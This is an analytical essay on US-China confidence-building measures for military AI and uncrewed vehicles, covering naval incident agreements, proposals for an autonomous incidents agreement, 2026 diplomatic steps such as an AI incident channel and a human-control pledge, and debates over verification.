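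The United States and China adopted more detailed rules in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), which draws on international collision regulations and the Pacific navies' Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. They added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015. According to CNAS, Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ones several times.

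Before the 2014 rules existed, Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who advised on the 1998 agreement's investigations, opposed an American-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas the United States and China disagree about what foreign militaries may do in the waters off China's coast. A rule about safe distances can't settle whether a ship should be there at all. This is a strong objection to off-limits areas in particular.

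He also pointed out that an agreement between navies would not apply to much of the harassment. In 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, and only one of them belonged to the navy. Two were cargo ships, which tried to catch the cable the Impeccable was towing and then stopped in front of the American ship. Uncrewed vehicles could worsen this problem, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a drone belongs to a military, a contractor or someone else.

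Some of his other arguments are weaker now. He thought an agreement would give China's navy a status it had not earned, and pointed out that the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none. China has since put carriers into service. He also thought the existing collision rules were enough. That may have been reasonable for crewed ships, but it is harder to defend for uncrewed ones, which several of the agreements do not cover.

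Another complaint is that agreements of this kind can do harm. CIMSEC's *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* says the 2015 rules add confusion to clearer law for the sake of the "good vibes hopefully generated by signing something". An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems would be open to the same criticism if its rules were vague.

Scharre and Horowitz accept that incidents continued after 1998 and 2014, though they do not answer these critics one by one. They argue that an agreement's value depends on its details and on how states carry it out, and that the earlier agreements may be something to build on. They also cite Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel who in 2020 recommended confidence-building measures for military AI and used the 1972 agreement as an example. One officer's article is weak evidence of Chinese interest. Scharre and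 Horowitz also do not address the disagreement over the law of the sea.

Rules can also limit an incident they fail to prevent. Indian and Chinese troops fought deadly clashes on their border in 2020 despite several agreements, but they mostly used fists and clubs. The agreements may have saved lives by discouraging the use of firearms. For autonomous systems, a comparable success might be that neither side shoots after a collision.

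### From the 2021 proposal to Shugart's version

After the Black Sea collision, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's co-author in 2020 and 2021, returned to the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023). She focused more on what states should do after an accident, and wanted a procedure that would establish responsibility and give governments a way to back down. She thought the timing was good because militaries were beginning to use the technology but had not yet decided how. Her argument about timing is weaker by the end of 2026, now that AI-guided drones are in use in Ukraine.

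Also in 2023, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. On Founders Pledge's advice, a fund run by the German charity Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000. The money paid for a workshop where Shugart and Scharre discussed a draft with officials, officers, academics and people from AI companies. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant thought the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone combined had spent on it before. This is a funder's account of its own project, but it suggests that little detailed work had been done.

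The participants also played out a crisis set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises near the Spratly Islands, the United States had sent forces to support the Philippines, and both sides had many autonomous systems in the area. Different groups considered how the crisis would unfold under different measures. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart explained that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway, and that its own vehicles would at least be predictable.

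The exercise also raised doubts about how much the rules would help once a crisis had begun. Governments might set them aside to apply pressure with uncrewed vehicles, because destroying a drone is less serious than killing a crew. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. It could keep a confrontation below the level of war but could also encourage more confrontations.

Shugart's 2024 report covers more vehicles than the 2021 proposal. Scharre and Horowitz wrote about autonomous systems, while Shugart includes all uncrewed vehicles because an observer usually cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering. This avoids arguments about how autonomous a vehicle is, but the agreement would also cover many ordinary remotely piloted drones, which militaries may be less willing to restrict.

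Shugart also prefers to amend existing agreements instead of starting with a new one. The 2014 memorandum appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It says commanders should not shine lasers at people, but has no rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. It calls for ships to communicate on radio frequencies that an uncrewed vessel may not be able to use. Negotiators could fix these gaps with small changes, without first agreeing on what autonomy means.

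He is also stricter about verification. In the CNAS report he recommends rules about what a rival can observe, such as a vehicle's movements, lights and broadcasts. He advises against relying on claims about whether the vehicle is autonomous or when it will return fire. That counts against two of the 2021 ideas, the markings and the shoot-second posture, which a rival could test only by shooting first.

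Shugart would begin with a declaration by the United States, preferably with allies, and then seek small amendments with China. A fuller agreement might follow, with shared radio frequencies, a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles and a signal that a vehicle is out of control. Either side could announce during a crisis that its uncrewed vehicles in some area would be unarmed, instead of having permanent off-limits areas. Either side could suspend any measure except the nuclear ban. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but lets states drop the rules when they are most useful.

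Horowitz still supports an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in his 2026 article. He describes it mainly as a forum where states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building on existing American-Chinese talks about incidents at sea. A forum would be easier to set up than a full set of rules, but an uncrewed boat would still need instructions for encounters with a rival's ship.

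## What would bring rivals to agree, and what the United States and China have agreed

A state can publish its test procedures on its own, but a hotline or a set of rules for drones at sea requires a rival's agreement. In their 2020 article *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney studied the conditions that led to the first confidence-building measures and concluded that such measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them. They still recommended talks that borrow from Cold War practice. States cannot be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until someone has fought with it, and talks may help them learn sooner.

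Suppose one navy regards sinking an uncrewed boat as a warning, because nobody dies, while its rival regards it as an attack on a warship. If officers from the two navies talked, they could discover this disagreement in an afternoon rather than after a boat had been sunk. Even if neither side changed its mind, each would know how the other was likely to respond. The weakness of such talks is that a navy that wants to protect its uncrewed boats has a reason to exaggerate how angrily it would react.

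Armies have gained some of the missing combat experience with AI since 2020. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler point out that militaries have used AI to plan and target strikes in the Middle East and Ukraine, and that American forces used it against Venezuela and Iran. But these wars provide little evidence of how two rivals at peace would react to a faulty drone, which is the situation confidence-building measures are meant for. Stokes and Remler also describe China's military as untested in its use of AI, so China might have more to learn from talks than the United States does.

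### What made the Cold War measures possible

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Scharre and Horowitz write in the CNAS report that both governments accepted that war might come, but wanted any war to result from a decision rather than an accident or misunderstanding. The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972, and a 1975 conference in Helsinki made confidence-building measures (CBMs) a formal concept.

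Military AI has not given governments a comparable scare. A lost drone is also much less frightening than a nuclear exchange, so leaders have less reason to compromise. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, states have no short list of AI weapons to notify one another about.

Helen Toner, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, suggested a way to build a shared interest without a crisis. She spoke on a panel with Scharre, Horowitz and Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Toner thought the United States should tell Russia and China plainly that machine learning was not ready for the battlefield, and she was puzzled that nobody said this more loudly. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon understood the problem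 better than outsiders thought, citing the fact that it had not deployed anything wildly unsafe. Scharre, however, had heard senior leaders say to go faster and work out testing later.

Hegseth's 2026 strategy fits Scharre's description better. Toner's message would also be harder to send now, because AI is far more capable and several armies are using it in combat. A narrower version, that no one yet knows how these systems behave when they interact with a rival's, would still be true.

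Toner also gave a Cold War example of sharing safety technology with an enemy. The United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, and by her account it gave them to the Soviets because nobody wanted a rogue Soviet officer to launch a nuclear weapon. This is a better precedent than civil nuclear security because the technology was for the weapons themselves. However, a lock, unlike better testing, does not make a weapon more effective.

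### India, Southeast Asia and cyberspace

Scharre and Horowitz also looked at confidence-building measures outside the American-Soviet relationship and found mixed results. India and Pakistan have a hotline meant to make accidental escalation less likely. The 1996 and 2005 border agreements between India and China did not prevent the 2020 clashes but probably made them less deadly. Such measures can therefore be useful between states that distrust each other and disagree about territory, as long as neither wants a larger war.

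Governments discuss confidence-building measures for the South China Sea in a regional forum run by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The forum works by consensus, which makes it hard to turn discussion into policy on contested issues. This is a reason to start with an agreement between only the United States and China, though it would not bind the Philippines or Vietnam, whose vessels also operate in those waters.

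Cyberspace is the closest comparison, because it also involves software that outsiders cannot see, but it is also the most discouraging. States could not agree on basic definitions, and some wanted to avoid limits on what they did. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that confidence-building measures depend on shared interests, which the United States, China and Russia do not clearly have in cyberspace. The prospects for military AI may be somewhat better, because no navy wants its own boat to ram someone by mistake, whereas states break into one another's networks on purpose and want to continue.

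Vignard, who led the UN institute's support for the cyber negotiations, told the panel that states had been discussing digital technologies at the UN for 15 years. She advised them to use the norms, confidence-building measures and legal rules they had already accepted before seeking new ones, much as Shugart later proposed amending the existing naval agreements. She thought the prospects for binding UN rules on any weapons were slim. The pandemic had made them worse, partly because some states refused to negotiate online. Diplomats had planned 25 days of talks on lethal autonomous weapons for 2020 and 2021, but had held five by March 2021.

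An agreement may also bind one side more than the other. Scharre and Horowitz write that democracies are often more likely to keep the agreements they sign, partly because their bureaucracies have strict compliance procedures. If a democracy gave up some military use of AI because it believed a rival had done the same, and the rival cheated, the democracy would be left vulnerable. Scharre and Horowitz suggest that states may therefore prefer a loose code of conduct that does not require them to restrain their capabilities. Such a code is easier to sign but offers less reassurance. This worry applies less to the two proposals discussed here, since a state that explains how it tests its systems, or keeps its boats at a safe distance, has not given up a weapon.

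### Chinese interest

The evidence that China wants such measures comes mostly from general statements and from experts such as Zhou Bo, a senior colonel who backed confidence-building measures in 2020. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Chinese government recognised in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, damage trust and escalate conflicts. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have also held a Track II dialogue.

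Toner described a 2018 conference at China's National University of Defense Technology, held mostly in Chinese, where two or three of the many presentations included recommendations about AI and stability. She said that Chinese representatives at international events often worry about speaking out of turn. Their public silence is therefore weak evidence that they are uninterested, and a conference for a Chinese audience is probably more informative than a speech abroad.

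Scharre had by then spent almost two years in Track II talks with Chinese military experts. He found that they talked about AI much as Americans did, and were well aware of its limits and generally sceptical of legally binding rules. They cared less about law and ethics than Americans or Europeans did, but were "deeply concerned about retaining human control". He thought authoritarian governments had their own reason to want human control, because their leaders want tight control over their armed forces. Lonergan also notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security.

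This gives China a reason to want reliable weapons even if its relations with the United States are bad, but no reason to be open about them. A party that wants control over its forces can test its AI strictly and keep every procedure secret. Chinese interest in human control is therefore better evidence that China would agree to rules about what machines may decide than that it would agree to publish its test practices.

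### From the nuclear statement to Shenzhen

Speakers on the 2021 panel discussed asking Russia and China to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre called this a "bare minimum". He said he did not know how rivals would agree on anything harder if they could not make even a non-binding statement on this. China met this minimum in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Stokes and Remler, the agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy".

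Progress then stalled. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, during Trump's visit to Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI. He told CNBC (2026) that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". By that reasoning, talks would be harder to defend in the United States if China caught up.

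Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at that round of trade talks the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

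Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are nearly the same. The American text has "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI", and it sets the next exchange for "by" November instead of "in" November. Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

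Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but its report does not mention military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, but the evidence for the military commitment is an American official's description of it. Neither side had explained how the commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

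It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders may have treated their conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange.

### How far these steps cover testing and incidents

None of the official steps covers the testing of military AI. The closest is Bessent's remark on 10 November that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, neither he nor China said that this exchange had happened. His words also describe the general models that companies sell, whereas Scharre and Horowitz wanted states to explain how they approve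 weapons.

An exchange about commercial models could still help, because the Pentagon wants to put new ones into military use quickly. But a pre-release test that might reveal dangerous advice about viruses would not show how a drone running the model behaves when its radio fails. In their white paper of December 2024, the experts went much further on military testing than their governments have.

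The incident channel is closer to the proposed autonomous incidents agreement, which might include a hotline. Its usefulness after a collision at sea would depend partly on who answers. Economic officials negotiated the channel alongside tariffs, whereas naval officers who could recognise a dangerous manoeuvre ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement. An admiral who had to reach a rival through a treasury department would lose time. The governments may have arranged something better without publishing it.

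The channel also works only after something has gone wrong. The two countries have not announced any new rule on how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship or how it should respond to a warning. Stokes and Remler had proposed in May that the two militaries discuss cases like this, including a collision between two countries' autonomous ships, and use recently revived military talks to work out shared principles.

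Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding has the same gap. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major actions and operations. Scharre and Horowitz worry about incidents that begin with something minor, such as a patrol boat unintentionally crossing a boundary. If a human approved the patrol in the morning but lost contact with the boat by noon, that approval would arguably satisfy a promise of human involvement without preventing the incident.

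### Whether agreements need verification

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. A confidence-building measure is not defective merely because it lacks inspectors.

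A CNAS commentary makes the opposite demand in its title, *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*. China's record gives that demand some support. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing has complied poorly with earlier commitments, such as a 2015 cybersecurity deal, and that this calls for vigilance. They favour talks anyway, because the United States can use them to say how it would respond to particular behaviour, and because they can help both sides tell an accident from an attack. They add that if China walks out, the United States will look like the more responsible country. This last argument is about reputation and would apply even if the talks made no one safer.

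On the 2021 panel, Vignard said that states which insist on verifiable agreements "will be waiting for years". Toner described research on having a computer check a system and report only the result, as a sniffer dog can check a suitcase without anyone opening it, but she said there was no good way yet to verify military AI. Horowitz said the Biological Weapons Convention had created a valuable norm without a verification system, though he thought the lack of one had perhaps made violations more likely. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the convention.

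How much verification matters depends on what a state gives up by believing its rival. A state risks little by opening an incident channel, because it can see whether anyone answers and does not have to believe what it hears. Rules about distance and manoeuvre are also fairly safe, because radar can check them.

The promise to keep humans involved is harder to check than either, since no radar can show whether a person approved a strike. This may not matter much in peacetime, because both governments say they want human control anyway, but it would matter more in a war. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fear among some Chinese and American scholars that combat will become too fast for people to follow, and that armies will hand decisions to machines to keep up. A commander who suspected that the other side had already done so would have a strong reason to break the promise and no way to check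 the suspicion.
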